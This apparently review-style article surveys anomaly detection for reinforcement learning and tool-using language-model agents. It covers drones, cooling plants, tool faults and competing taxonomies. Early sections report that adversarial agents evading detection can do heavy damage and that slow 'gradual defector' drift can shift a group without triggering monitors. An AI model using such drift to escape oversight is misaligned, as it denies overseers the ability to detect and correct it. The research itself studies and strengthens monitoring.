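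Normal-looking actions can also do a lot of damage. In Kazari and colleagues' food-gathering task, an adversary that tried to avoid detection hurt the team as much as the most damaging attack, and the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. They suggest this happened because teammates whose observations have little in common can't predict each other well, and because a task that needs very precise cooperation can fail after a small change in one agent's policy.

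### Sudden switches and gradual adaptation

The other agent may also change gradually. If the forklift driver's probability of yielding falls by 0.001 at each crossing, it drops from 0.9 to 0.3 over 600 crossings. A detector that compares the last 50 crossings with the 50 before them finds an average difference of 0.05 throughout. Chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.10, so the detector cannot reliably distinguish the drift from noise. For a sudden switch from 0.9 to 0.3, the same comparison gives a difference of 0.6, or almost eight standard deviations.

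A fixed reference would detect the drift, because after 300 crossings the driver has yielded at about 62% of the last 50, some four standard deviations below the original 90%. But it would also raise false alarms as harmless changes build up over the months. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes this trade-off for groups of AI agents in which one turns against the others. If the reference adapts over time instead, a gradual defector can escape detection and gain a large influence. The paper also proves that for any adaptive reference, some strategy can shift the group without detection by any amount up to a limit that depends on the system.

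The same difficulty arises with a single agent. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested detectors on simulated robots and found that they never raise an alarm when drift is slower than a certain rate. At somewhat higher rates, a hopping robot lost its balance within about 30 steps of the start of the drift, but the detector needed about 50 steps of data.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent that compares an opponent's recent actions with its long-run record, and tests it on Leduc, a very small version of poker. The agent's AUROC for detecting a change was 0.856 when the opponent changed gradually over 20 to 40 hands, 0.884 and 0.871 for two sudden switches, and 0.902 for an opponent that first encouraged one response and then exploited it. The 95% intervals overlap, so the order is only weak evidence that gradual change is harder to detect. Gradual change also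 hurt the agent's performance least. Even this gradual change, which ended within 40 hands, is fast compared with people changing their habits over months.

Hu and colleagues also removed the shift detector and retrained the agent. The agent's average recovery time after a change rose from 8.9 hands to 24.9, so a detector can be worth having even with an AUROC below 0.9.

Gradual change also makes it unclear what counts as the anomaly. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) measures an opponent's changes partly by the number of times it switches policy. An opponent that changes slightly after every game has almost as many switches as games, and there may be no particular step at which its normal behaviour ended. This makes detection delay hard to define.

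Some agents are supposed to adapt. Between sessions of a 120,000-hand match, the poker program Libratus computed new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. Its policy changed repeatedly, but the procedure that changed it stayed the same. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* treats the opponent as a mechanism that reacts to the history of play. Under that description, Libratus's new responses are normal, and a change in the mechanism would be an anomaly. For a warehouse vehicle that trained with scripted workers, workers who adapt to its habits are an anomaly, because nothing in training reacted to those habits. The same behaviour might be normal if the vehicle had trained with workers who adapted.

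When the agent keeps learning too, each side's changes affect the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that the data then never come from a stable combination of policies, so no period of normal behaviour can serve as a fixed reference. Kazari and colleagues avoid this by training their predictors only after the team has stopped learning. Gauthier and colleagues leave open how learning agents would respond if their deviations were detected.

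## Reports from agents in real operation

When a machine fails in real operation, nobody has chosen the anomaly in advance, so its engineers have to find the cause from whatever the machine recorded. There seem to be few detailed public accounts of such failures in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The most informative ones here concern racing drones and the cooling of large buildings.

### Eleven events in drones and buildings

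*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift estimates its position from a camera and motion sensors, and a policy trained in simulation turns that estimate into flight commands. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its policy was also trained in simulation and commands the motors directly.

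*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran cooling systems, first at a university and then at a complex of shops and apartments. Every five minutes it chose water temperatures, flow rates and which equipment to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. Over three months at each site, it used 9% and 13% less energy, respectively, than the rule-based controller that ran on alternate days.

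The people who built each agent also assigned the causes but did not sort them into types, so the types in the second column come from applying the five definitions to their descriptions.

| Event | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swift hit the human pilot's drone in 4 races | Novel entity | Swift's policy receives no information about its opponent |
| Swift hit a gate in 4 races | Unclear | the collision itself |
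| MonoRace's accelerometer went past its limit | Observation corruption | readings disagreed with a model of the drone and with the camera |
| MonoRace's camera sent garbled images | Observation corruption | saved images, and a cable touching other hardware |
| MonoRace's camera tilted on its mount after impacts | Observation corruption | gates appeared in the wrong part of the image |
| MonoRace's forces and motor speeds differed from the simulator's | Dynamics shift | onboard measurements |
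| MonoRace hit another team's drone | Novel entity | it had no means of detecting other drones |
| The cooling plant's thermometers drifted, then jumped when recalibrated | Observation corruption | two thermometers on the same water disagreed |
| The plant's sensors stuck, dropped out or gave impossible values | Observation corruption | inspection of the data |
| Dirt built up in the plant's heat exchangers until cleaning | Dynamics shift | known behaviour of the equipment |
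| New software carried out the cooling agent's commands | Dynamics shift | the engineers made the change |

The rival drones count as novel entities, not as other-agent changes, because neither policy learned to fly around other aircraft. Swift's opponent is also an example of a new object that can be detected from the policy's input only on contact. The camera may have filmed the opponent, but the position estimate passed to the policy cannot represent it.

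The table contains no reward change. The closest case came from the cooling project, where engineers and building staff loosened limits on the agent's behaviour after finding that the limits sometimes left it no permitted action. The staff's requirements had formally changed, but the engineers entered the new limits themselves, so nobody had to detect the change.

Swift's gate collisions may not be anomalies, because a policy that flies this close to the drone's limits will sometimes hit a gate even when conditions match its training. MonoRace's policies crashed in roughly one in ten simulated flights under conditions similar to those they had trained in.

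### Finding MonoRace's faulty sensor

MonoRace's accelerometer could measure up to 16 g, or 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Its policy produced thrusts of up to 7 g, and vibration and noise pushed the readings past the limit, where some became wildly wrong. The drone used these readings to update its estimated position, so it sometimes steered as if it were somewhere else and crashed. Most of these crashes happened in a manoeuvre where the drone flies through an upper gate and dives back through the one below.

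A gap between the measured acceleration and the model's prediction could also have come from a real force pushing the drone, just as a steady wind can be mistaken for a drifting sensor. The team used camera images to settle the question. They replayed the log of a crash through two versions of the position estimate, one that relied on the accelerometer and one that used the drone's physical model while the sensor was over its limit. They then calculated where the gates should appear in the images under each version. The second version's gates lined up with the real ones, and its path led into the gate that the drone had hit.

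The repair is a transition detector running on a real drone. When measured and modelled accelerations differ by more than a threshold, the drone uses the modelled value and gives more weight to its camera. The policy that won the main event crashed in two of four flights without this repair and in none of three with it. If the repair did nothing, both crashes would still fall among the four flights without it 29% of the time (4/7 × 3/6). The flight counts are therefore weak evidence that the repair works, and the replayed log is much better evidence.

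The camera fault had a related trigger, which was a long cable bending under high thrust and touching other components. The resulting interference garbled between 8% and 75% of the images in each of the ten recorded flights, but only two flights ended in a crash. In one, the camera failed completely, and in the other, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image before it hit a gate. Examining only the crashes would have missed the fault in eight flights.

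Bahnam and colleagues treat the two faults separately, though both appeared mainly at high acceleration and could have occurred together. The accelerometer repair also depended on the camera when the camera was most likely to fail, at least until the team fixed the hardware.

The tilted camera was easier to handle. After a crash or repair, the team flew a cautious policy around the track, then searched for the camera angles that made the predicted gates overlap best with the observed ones. In ten simulated flights with known errors of up to 2 degrees, the search recovered each angle to within 1 degree on average.

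On MonoRace's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the simulator's values, at times by more than 30%, but the drone finished the lap with no visible harm from this dynamics shift. Bahnam and colleagues attribute this to training in which the simulator's physical parameters varied at random.

### Two thermometers on the same water

Chillers cool a building's water, and at these sites several fed one shared pipe. When only one was running, the thermometers at its outlet and in the shared pipe measured nearly the same water, so their readings should have agreed. Luo and colleagues plotted one against the other and found that they sometimes disagreed. You can't tell from the plot alone which thermometer drifted, but the readings jumped when technicians recalibrated the chillers' sensors, which suggests that those sensors had drifted. The check works only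 when a single chiller is running.

The agent retrained every day on the latest data and learned to correct for some of the miscalibration. Recalibration may itself be an anomaly for such an agent, because the correction it has learned suddenly becomes an error.

Several types of anomaly also overlapped. Over the same months, the sensors could drift, the heat exchangers could collect dirt, the weather changed, and engineers updated the software that carried out the agent's commands. At one site, energy savings grew during the experiment. Luo and colleagues suggest three possible reasons (a better-trained model, software fixes and autumn weather) but could not separate their effects.

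Automatic checks caught many sensor faults while the agent was running. Engineers found others only by watching the agent's performance closely, or because the building's own control system had taken over. There is no count of either group, and no evidence of how many faults went undetected.

### Missing comparisons and missing true states

Among these reports, the cooling project comes closest to a matched comparison, with its alternate-day design. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. But the rule-based controller worked with the same drifting thermometers and dirty heat exchangers on its days. The comparison therefore estimates which controller saves more energy, and can't show how a faulty sensor affected energy use. Measuring that would require comparing hours with and without the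 fault under the same controller.

The same limit applies to Loon, a project that provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A balloon steers only by rising or sinking into a wind that blows the right way. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes a test above Peru in which a learned controller flew one balloon while the older algorithm flew another nearby. A second test, over the Pacific, lasted 39 days and included nearly 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller kept its balloons near their target more often and used less power.

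Candido, who was the project's chief technology officer, names no sensor fault, crash or other anomaly, though some may have occurred. The balloons observed the wind directly only at their current and recent positions, and weather forecasts were not always accurate, so an unusual wind would have been hard to tell from a poor forecast.

Crashes also get more attention than anomalies that an agent survives. MonoRace's most reliable policy succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%). Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the five failures to hardware or development work, without giving a breakdown. The successful flights could have included faults that the policy coped with.

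The most serious gap is the lack of measurements of the true state. Before its races, Swift flew in a hall where external cameras tracked its exact position. Kaufmann and colleagues could then measure sensing errors by comparing the estimated position with the true one, and dynamics errors by comparing the true motion with the simulated motion. The sensing errors looked random, while the dynamics errors were largely repeatable. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further before the races. The Abu Dhabi competition banned external tracking, so MonoRace's team had to reconstruct the drone's position from the sensors they were trying to check. The cooling plant had duplicate sensors for only some quantities.

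It can be unclear which working systems use reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the cooling project as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also excludes the cooling of Google's data centres, for lack of a public primary source showing that a reinforcement learning controller is used, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there.

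### Language-model agents and changing software

Developers train many language-model agents partly by reinforcement learning. These agents work by calling tools, such as a web search or a payment service, and reading the results. Most of their environment is software that other people change without warning, and they learn about it largely through text.

The five types also apply to agents that use tools. An outdated number from a stock-lookup tool is observation corruption. A renamed parameter that makes the old call fail is a dynamics shift, and an extra tool in the list is a novel entity. A change to a company's refund rules is a reward change because it changes which answers count as correct, and an agent with the old policy document will keep approving refunds under the old rules.

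In the 2026 experiments, researchers made the changes on purpose, so the measurements are little evidence of how often such changes happen in use. The experiments did include clean runs, which the field reports lack.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that fail with an error message with tools that return a well-formed but wrong answer. The 270 tools were simulated. Some faults affected only the first call and others were permanent. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with and without a prompt that alerts the agent to possible tool failures.

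| Agent | No fault | Error message, first call | Error message, permanent | Wrong answer, first call | Wrong answer, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

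Without a warning, a wrong answer on only the first call did as much damage as a wrong answer on every call. A second call would have returned the right answer, but an agent that noticed nothing odd had no reason to make one. The warning made agents about four to six times as likely to succeed when an answer was wrong, and lowered success by at most 2.5 points when nothing was wrong. Part of the problem was therefore that the agents did not check for errors they could have noticed. Both models are from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

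*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on professional and office tasks. It removed, added or falsified information in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Scores fell by an average of 21.8% on one set of tasks and 26.4% on the other. On the first set, the loss ranged from 2.5% to 46.6% across models.

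They also read 30 runs in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had solved the clean task and failed the altered one. In 27 of them the model never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect its inputs in any of the 30. These counts don't give a detection rate, because the sample excludes runs in which the model noticed the problem and recovered. Each model also attempted each version only once, so some of the failures may have been due to chance. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten would fail an altered copy one time in ten even if the change made no difference.

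The evidence conflicts on which changes do the most harm. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21 points, while adding or removing a tool lowered it by about 5, though each group contained only 19 to 23 cases. One rewritten description falsely stated that a file reader opened only certain file types. The tool still worked and gave no error, so the agent had no sign that the description was false.

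*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) found the opposite with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Extra tools with similar descriptions caused most of the damage, while outdated descriptions or renamed parameters did less damage on their own. The outdated descriptions mentioned old parameter names only in examples, and the model could still read the correct list, which may explain much of the difference.

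In that study, a simple program that compared each call with the tool's current parameter list flagged 65 of the 67 failures that the changes had caused. This check takes little compute, but it needs an accurate list, and it would not flag a valid call that an agent made because of a false description.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also read 11 entries in the public change logs of Notion, a note-taking service, and Stripe, a payment company. Six matched the changes the researchers had made to descriptions and parameters, three resembled the extra tools they had added, and two were larger redesigns. The entries show that real services change in these ways, but not how any agent coped.

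*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs from different periods of the web, keeping the content and tasks the same. Training a small model on the oldest design raised the share of tasks it completed there only from 22.0% to 23.0%, and lowered it from 18.8% to 9.7% on a modern design with pop-up advertisements. The model was trained to imitate recorded solutions, not with reinforcement learning. The pages' appearance, the steps needed to use them and the objects on them all changed together, so the results can't show how much of the loss came from observation corruption, dynamics shift or novel entities.

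How reinforcement learning affects an agent's response to changing tools is still poorly measured. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that two earlier benchmarks with changing tools did not consider post-training, the stage after a model's initial training when reinforcement learning is used. *SoK* (2026), a review of the stored routines that language-model agents reuse, reports that these routines can break when tools or data formats change, and that current systems largely lack any way to detect such changes early. Without early detection, a renamed field or a reworded page is likely to go unnoticed until a task fails, and may never be noticed if the agent returns a plausible wrong answer.

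## Where published taxonomies disagree

Researchers disagree about how to sort anomalies and even about which changes count as anomalies. The 2023 paper that introduced PEDM, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, states that the field has no common understanding of what "out-of-distribution" means for an agent. Tom Haider, its first author, also co-wrote papers on the subject in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and the four papers use different definitions.

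### Ten ways to sort anomalies

In 2021, Haider and colleagues started from the standard formal model, which has five elements: the states S, the actions A, the transition probabilities P, the reward function R and the distribution of starting states μ₀. They traced each of seven warehouse hazards to one or two of these elements. An unusual starting position, for example, is a change in μ₀. The model has no separate element for observations, so a noisy sensor most naturally counts as a change in the states.

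In the same year, Danesh and Fern sorted anomalies by where the experimenter introduces them. A sensor-injected anomaly corrupts the observations before they reach the policy. A dynamics-injected anomaly changes a physical parameter of the simulator, such as gravity.

Müller and colleagues make only one distinction, between familiar and unfamiliar contexts. A context is a setting that determines the possible states and the transition probabilities. An ideal detector would learn a density p(c) that is higher for every normal context c than for any anomalous one. The agent usually can't observe the context, so the detector has to infer it from the data.

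The PEDM paper counts only severe perturbations of the decision process as out-of-distribution. As Nasvytis and colleagues quote it, these must "effectively change the semantics of the system", so a change that affects only the observations doesn't qualify. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, which change the observations but not the dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which change the transition function.

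*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* defines a single transition as out-of-distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training.

Balloch distinguishes novelties in objects from novelties in the agent's actions, and also sorts novelties by how they affect the solution to the task. Lava that becomes safe to cross is a shortcut, and lava that becomes harmful is a barrier. A door that needs a different key is a "delta", which changes the solution without making it clearly easier or harder.

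Two schemes from 2026 are more detailed. OOD-RL-Bench, by Mittag and colleagues, divides faults into four families: observation, temporal, distributional, and action or dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues classify anomalies by the five components that generate a step: initial state, observation, policy implementation, dynamics and reward.

The last scheme comes from work on maintaining language-model agents. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides anomalies into those inside one agent and those between agents. The first group covers reasoning, planning, action, memory and environment. The second covers task specification, security, communication, trust, emergent behaviour and termination. The survey counts an event as an anomaly only if it interrupts the task or keeps the agent from completing it effectively.

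### Six events under every scheme

The table applies each scheme to six events. In the changed-goal event, only what the operator wants changes. Nasvytis and colleagues discuss the hailstorm, using the example of a self-driving car whose cameras and tyres are affected at once. Most of the other entries are interpretations of definitions written with different examples in mind.

| Scheme | Hailstorm | Stuck actuator | Sensor drift | New pallet | Driver stops yielding | Changed goal |
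|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues, 2021 | states and transitions | actions or transitions | states | states | probably states and transitions | reward |
| Danesh and Fern | both classes | dynamics-injected | sensor-injected | no class, unless it changes the physics | unclear | no class |
| Müller and colleagues | unfamiliar | unfamiliar | unfamiliar | unfamiliar | unfamiliar | familiar |
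| PEDM paper, 2023 | counts because of the icy road | counts if severe | doesn't count | counts if it is a new concept | counts if severe | unclear |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | both classes | semantic | sensory | sensory if only its look is new, otherwise semantic | semantic | no class |
| Changed transition probabilities, 2025 | counts | counts | depends on what "state" means | counts once it behaves differently | counts | doesn't count |
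| Balloch | no class | action | no class | object | object, if the driver is one | no class |
| OOD-RL-Bench | observation, and action or dynamics | action or dynamics | observation or temporal | no class | action or dynamics | no class |
| Wibowo and colleagues | observation and dynamics | dynamics | observation | initial state, or dynamics if it arrives mid-trip | dynamics | reward |
| AgentOps survey, if the task fails | environment | action | environment | environment | environment, or between agents | task specification |

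Only three of the ten schemes have a definite class for a changed goal. The schemes conflict most directly over sensor drift, which the PEDM paper excludes and most of the others cover.

### Whether a faulty sensor counts

The argument for leaving out sensor faults is that they don't change the environment. When the warehouse vehicle's camera turns grainy, the shelves and the best route stay the same. But a frozen policy acts on the readings, and wrong readings can reduce its reward as much as altered physics. In Danesh and Fern's tests, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah lost 24% to 29% of its reward with a sensor anomaly and 28% to 31% with altered dynamics. The narrow definition would count only the altered dynamics as anomalies.

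Nasvytis and colleagues object that the narrow definition leaves no term for faults that much of the earlier research studied. The definition can also class a useful alarm as false. In their hailstorm example, suppose ice on the lens sets off the car's detector a minute before the car reaches the icy road. Under the narrow definition, the alarm is false when it goes off because the road under the car is still normal, even though it gives the driver a minute's warning.

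Danesh and Fern call the whole problem "out-of-distribution dynamics detection", which is confusing because half of their anomalies affect sensors. The label makes sense only if "dynamics" means how the sensor readings change over time, whatever the cause. The definition based on transition probabilities is ambiguous in the same way. A drifting sensor changes the probability of the next state if "state" means the sensor readings, but not if it means the machine's true position.

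Müller and colleagues object on more practical grounds that detecting random noise and dead or miscalibrated sensors may not be worthwhile, because engineers can easily simulate these faults and train the agent to cope with them. They make an exception for drift, because it changes over time. They also argue that many published tests are ordinary pattern recognition, since a detector that spots a noisy image or a screen from another game would work as well if no agent were involved.

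This criticism of the tests is fair, but it assumes that the engineers thought of the fault beforehand. Five of the eleven events reported from racing drones and cooling plants were observation corruption, including a loose cable and an accelerometer pushed past its limit by vibration. A taxonomy without a category for observation corruption would leave out the most common kind of event in those reports.

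Research on coping with change has the opposite gap. Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of studies onto their five components, and none of those studies tested a change in the observation mechanism.

### Where a stuck motor belongs

Most of the schemes group a motor stuck at half speed, whatever the policy commands, with changes in the dynamics such as wind, because the two can be identical in simulation. For their robots with continuous controls, Danesh and Fern simulate wind by adding a value to the action. The tests that accompany PEDM include an action offset, which also adds a constant to the action. If the two constants are equal, the simulated robot moves the same way in both cases, and no detector could tell the wind from the faulty motor.

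Published taxonomies disagree on whether to separate action faults from dynamics faults. Mittag and colleagues put both in one family in OOD-RL-Bench, but in their later study of the detector ACTI they list "action execution faults" beside observation corruption and changed dynamics. According to Wibowo and colleagues, Robust Gymnasium also treats disturbances to the executed action as a separate group. In their 2021 poster, Haider and colleagues linked vehicle malfunctions to two elements and put one of the two ticks in brackets.

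A separate class for actuator faults makes sense for a machine that measures what its motors do. Suppose the policy commands speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 while a stuck motor delivers 0.5 each time. A log of commands and positions shows only that the vehicle moved too far, then not far enough, then correctly, and uneven grip could cause the same errors. If the log also includes the motor's measured speed, it shows differences from the command of +0.3, −0.3 and 0, which point to the motor whatever the floor is like. Without that measurement, engineers could include the class in a test plan but couldn't assign a real fault to it.

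### Rewards, objects and other people

Most of the detection schemes have no class for reward changes. Müller and colleagues exclude them deliberately. They say that comparing rewards statistically works well when rewards are available, but they expect rewards to be absent after deployment. They define a context by its states and transitions, so an agent given a new goal is still in a "familiar" context. Reward changes are also neglected outside detection research. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on agents that must cope with new situations without further training, and listed variation in the reward function among the settings that needed more benchmarks.

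Leaving a type of anomaly out of a taxonomy can make a detector appear more general than it is. Nasvytis and colleagues define generalized out-of-distribution detection as identifying "any type of anomaly in the environment". Their formal model includes a reward function, but neither of their two classes covers a change in it. A warehouse manager who took "any type" literally would wrongly expect an alarm when the priorities change. Mittag and colleagues are more careful in the ACTI study. They count a change in any component as out-of-distribution, but state that they investigate only changes that appear in the stream of observations, actions and transitions.

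A novel object can affect several components at once. Stepping on lava carried a penalty of 1 and ended the episode until Balloch made the lava safe, which removed both effects. Under Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy, this is both a dynamics change and a reward change, whereas Balloch treats it as one novelty that opens a shortcut. Balloch's description is closer to how a person would report the event, but the list of components is more useful for choosing a monitor, since only a monitor that reads rewards could detect the missing penalty itself.

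Kirk and colleagues note that other players could be treated as part of the dynamics function, which would make variation in the players mathematically the same problem as variation in the environment. They still left multi-agent work out of their survey, because its methods tend to be quite different and explicitly use the fact that the variation comes from other players. Detection experiments support this separation. When Kazari and colleagues modelled a teammate's actions directly, they detected the most damaging attacks almost perfectly, while a detector that scored only each agent's observations did far worse.

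A separate class for other agents is justified because it identifies extra information for engineers to record. Danesh and Fern list "the behavior of other actors" among the reasons an environment may change after deployment, but their definition of a dynamics anomaly mentions only physical parameters, so it is unclear whether a driver who stops yielding would qualify.

### What "semantic" means

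Nasvytis and colleagues take the word "semantic" from image classification, where it has a precise meaning. Their source is a 2021 survey by Jingkang Yang and colleagues, in which each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as "cat". A semantic anomaly changes the distribution of labels, while a sensory anomaly changes only the distribution of inputs.

For a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, a pencil sketch of a cat is a sensory anomaly because it looks unusual but "cat" is still the right answer. A photograph of a horse is a semantic anomaly because neither "cat" nor "dog" is right.

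An agent has no labels, so Nasvytis and colleagues use the transition function instead, and call the two kinds of semantic anomaly "very similar". The similarity is weak. Raising gravity from 9.8 to 10.5 is a semantic anomaly in their scheme, but unlike with the horse, the robot can still choose every action it needs, and the best action may not change. An unfamiliar road sign is a new concept, like the horse, but it doesn't change the physics of the road. If it changes nothing else, their scheme would classify it as sensory.

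In image classification, as Yang and colleagues note, a change in the labels also changes the inputs, so a detector that examines only the inputs has a change to detect. Oil on the warehouse floor changes the transitions but can leave every image looking normal. On Acrobot, the two-link pendulum, a state detector performed close to chance on scaled movements, although an engineer relying on the analogy with image classification might expect it to catch semantic anomalies.

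Müller and colleagues use "semantic" more loosely still. They ask for anomalies "semantically rooted in the environment", meaning events that make sense in the agent's world, as opposed to noise that a researcher adds to the data. Their examples are occasional road workers and traffic signs that the agent never saw in training. Stronger gravity would hardly qualify, though Nasvytis and colleagues treat it as a clear example of a semantic anomaly.

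Nasvytis and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a shared vocabulary links reinforcement learning to the larger literature on anomalies. They also acknowledge that the PEDM paper's "semantic" anomalies are in effect the ones Danesh and Fern called "dynamics-injected". The older name seems better because it identifies which part of the process changed, whereas "semantic" invites the wrong comparison and implies that a physical property such as gravity has a meaning.

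### Departure or harm

Some researchers count any departure from training conditions as an anomaly, and others require it to do damage. The AgentOps survey requires a failed or interrupted task. The PEDM paper is in between, since it calls for an alarm in situations that agents "have never seen before and do not know how to handle". A plastic pallet that a vehicle has never seen but steers around without trouble meets only the first of these two conditions. The paper's definition covers only severe perturbations, but its tests of PEDM also include minor ones.

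Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) write in *Can you trust your Agent?* that an unknown situation doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful decision, and that a safety monitor shouldn't intervene if the environment changes only slightly and the policy can still do its task. In their experiments, it was difficult to tell harmless unknown events from potentially unsafe ones. They also found that standard ways of evaluating a detector can mislead, depending on how the researcher defines "unknown".

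The definition of an anomaly can greatly change a detector's score, as a made-up example shows. A vehicle makes 1,000 trips, and plastic pallets are present on 100 of them. It hits something on 5 of those 100 trips and on 9 of the other 900. A detector flags all 100 trips with plastic pallets and no others. If an anomaly is a departure, the detector is perfect. If an anomaly is a harm, 95 of its 100 alarms are false and it misses 9 of the 14 collisions. The most useful fact for the manager is that a flagged trip is five times as likely to end in a collision as an unflagged one, and neither score shows this.

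Defining anomalies by harm matches what people care about, but harm depends on the policy as well as the event. If engineers retrain the vehicle so that it no longer hits plastic pallets, the pallets stop being anomalies, though nothing else in the warehouse has changed. Harm is also certain only once it happens, and by then an alarm is too late. Defining anomalies by departure is more stable, but it leaves the engineer to decide which departures to report.

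### Training an agent to ignore changes

Müller and colleagues trace this last difficulty to a conflict they call the generalization-detection dilemma. Researchers who want agents to generalize train them to ignore whatever doesn't matter for the task. The usual methods randomly vary the simulator, alter the training images, or teach the network to treat two situations alike if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states. An agent that has learned to ignore a change may no longer represent it at all. Müller and colleagues leave open whether training for generalization makes detection worse in practice, but it could do so in two ways.

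Training can remove evidence of an anomaly from the agent's network. The state detector that Zhang and colleagues tested on Atari games reads the last hidden layer of the policy network. If training has taught a vehicle's network to produce the same activations for wooden and plastic pallets, a detector that reads those activations can't do better than chance at telling them apart, even if the pallets differ in colour and a detector that reads the camera image could easily distinguish them.

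Second, varied training widens the range of outcomes that count as normal. Suppose a model trained on a single floor predicts where a vehicle will stop with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Oil that adds 7 centimetres then puts the vehicle 7 standard deviations from the prediction. If training also included floors with many levels of grip, and this alone made the stopping point vary with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the total standard deviation would be √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1 centimetres. The same oil would then add only 1.4 standard deviations. A model with a memory could recover much of the lost sensitivity by estimating the current floor's grip from the last few stops.

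The second effect also changes which events are anomalies, if an anomaly is a departure from training. The drone MonoRace trained with randomly varied physical parameters, and the forces on its fastest lap were far from the simulator's values. If the random range had included those forces, the lap would have fallen within the training conditions and would not have been a dynamics shift.

Müller and colleagues conclude that engineers should want an agent that both acts sensibly under new conditions and reports them. They argue that a complete objective is hard to write down, since a self-driving car or a factory involves many tasks and safety rules at once. A flaw in the objective can produce an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. Such an agent learns to ignore whatever is irrelevant to that goal, including things that may matter to people, like the forest fire beside the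 highway. Müller and colleagues are equally wary of agents that adapt to every new situation on the spot, because an agent that has adapted treats an anomaly as normal before anyone has heard of it.

One remedy is to train a separate detector after the policy, using only observations and actions from normal runs. Müller and colleagues list this option for other reasons, such as manufacturers refusing access to the network, but it would also avoid the first problem. Recordings from the warehouse itself would help with the second, because they cover one floor instead of a thousand simulated ones.

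Neither remedy determines which changes are too small to report. Müller and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to decide, and point to the specifications where developers of autonomous cars list the conditions, such as weather and traffic, in which a car must be safe.

### The environment or the agent's conduct

The schemes also differ on where to look for the anomaly. Wang and colleagues, whose detector OIL-AD checks taxi and ship trips for anomalies, look in the agent's behaviour. They attribute anomalous behaviour to an unexpected transition or to an anomalous intention, which they express as a different reward function. For example, a taxi driver may take a detour to raise the fare.

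"A changed reward" has two nearly opposite meanings. The dishonest taxi driver follows a new goal, so the route changes and an observer can detect it without reading any rewards. When the warehouse manager gives chilled goods priority, the goal changes but the frozen policy doesn't. The vehicle's trips look the same as before, so a detector has to read the rewards to find the change. A researcher who reports that a detector "finds reward changes" could mean either kind.

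The AgentOps survey counts reasoning and planning errors as anomalies, even when none of the components that generate a step has changed. The most common reasoning error it describes is hallucination, in which a language model produces false or irrelevant text. If a model hallucinated at the same rate in training and in use, no component has changed, and Wibowo and colleagues would find no shift. Under the survey's definition, every hallucination that ruins a task is still an anomaly.

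The two definitions can give very different results. The survey lists WebPilot, an early web-browsing agent, as completing 37.2% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark. By the survey's definition, an anomaly occurred in the other 62.8% of runs, whereas by the definition based on departures, the agent is working normally if it has always failed that often.

The survey also cites a stricter definition from earlier work, which picks out a single step of a failed run. Let f(σ) be 1 if the run σ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i corrected. Step i is the anomalous one if

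f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1

Suppose the vehicle slides on oil into a shelf, and braking earlier at either step 5 or step 6 would have prevented the collision. Both steps satisfy the condition, even though the vehicle braked exactly as it had learned to and the oil on the floor was the cause. If the vehicle instead made two separate mistakes, each enough to ruin the trip, no step satisfies the condition, because correcting one mistake leaves the other.

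In their survey, Wang and colleagues call this definition quite limited for other reasons. It covers only the run itself, but an agent can also go wrong because of its instructions, or finish a task with an incorrect answer. Their broader definition includes these cases but no longer indicates where to look for an anomaly.

The survey's approach is clearly more useful for maintenance, though. A company that runs language-model agents wants to know which part to repair. It can fix a faulty memory or a badly written task, but it may have no control over a change in the dynamics, such as an outside service renaming a parameter.

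### Which schemes predict the right detector

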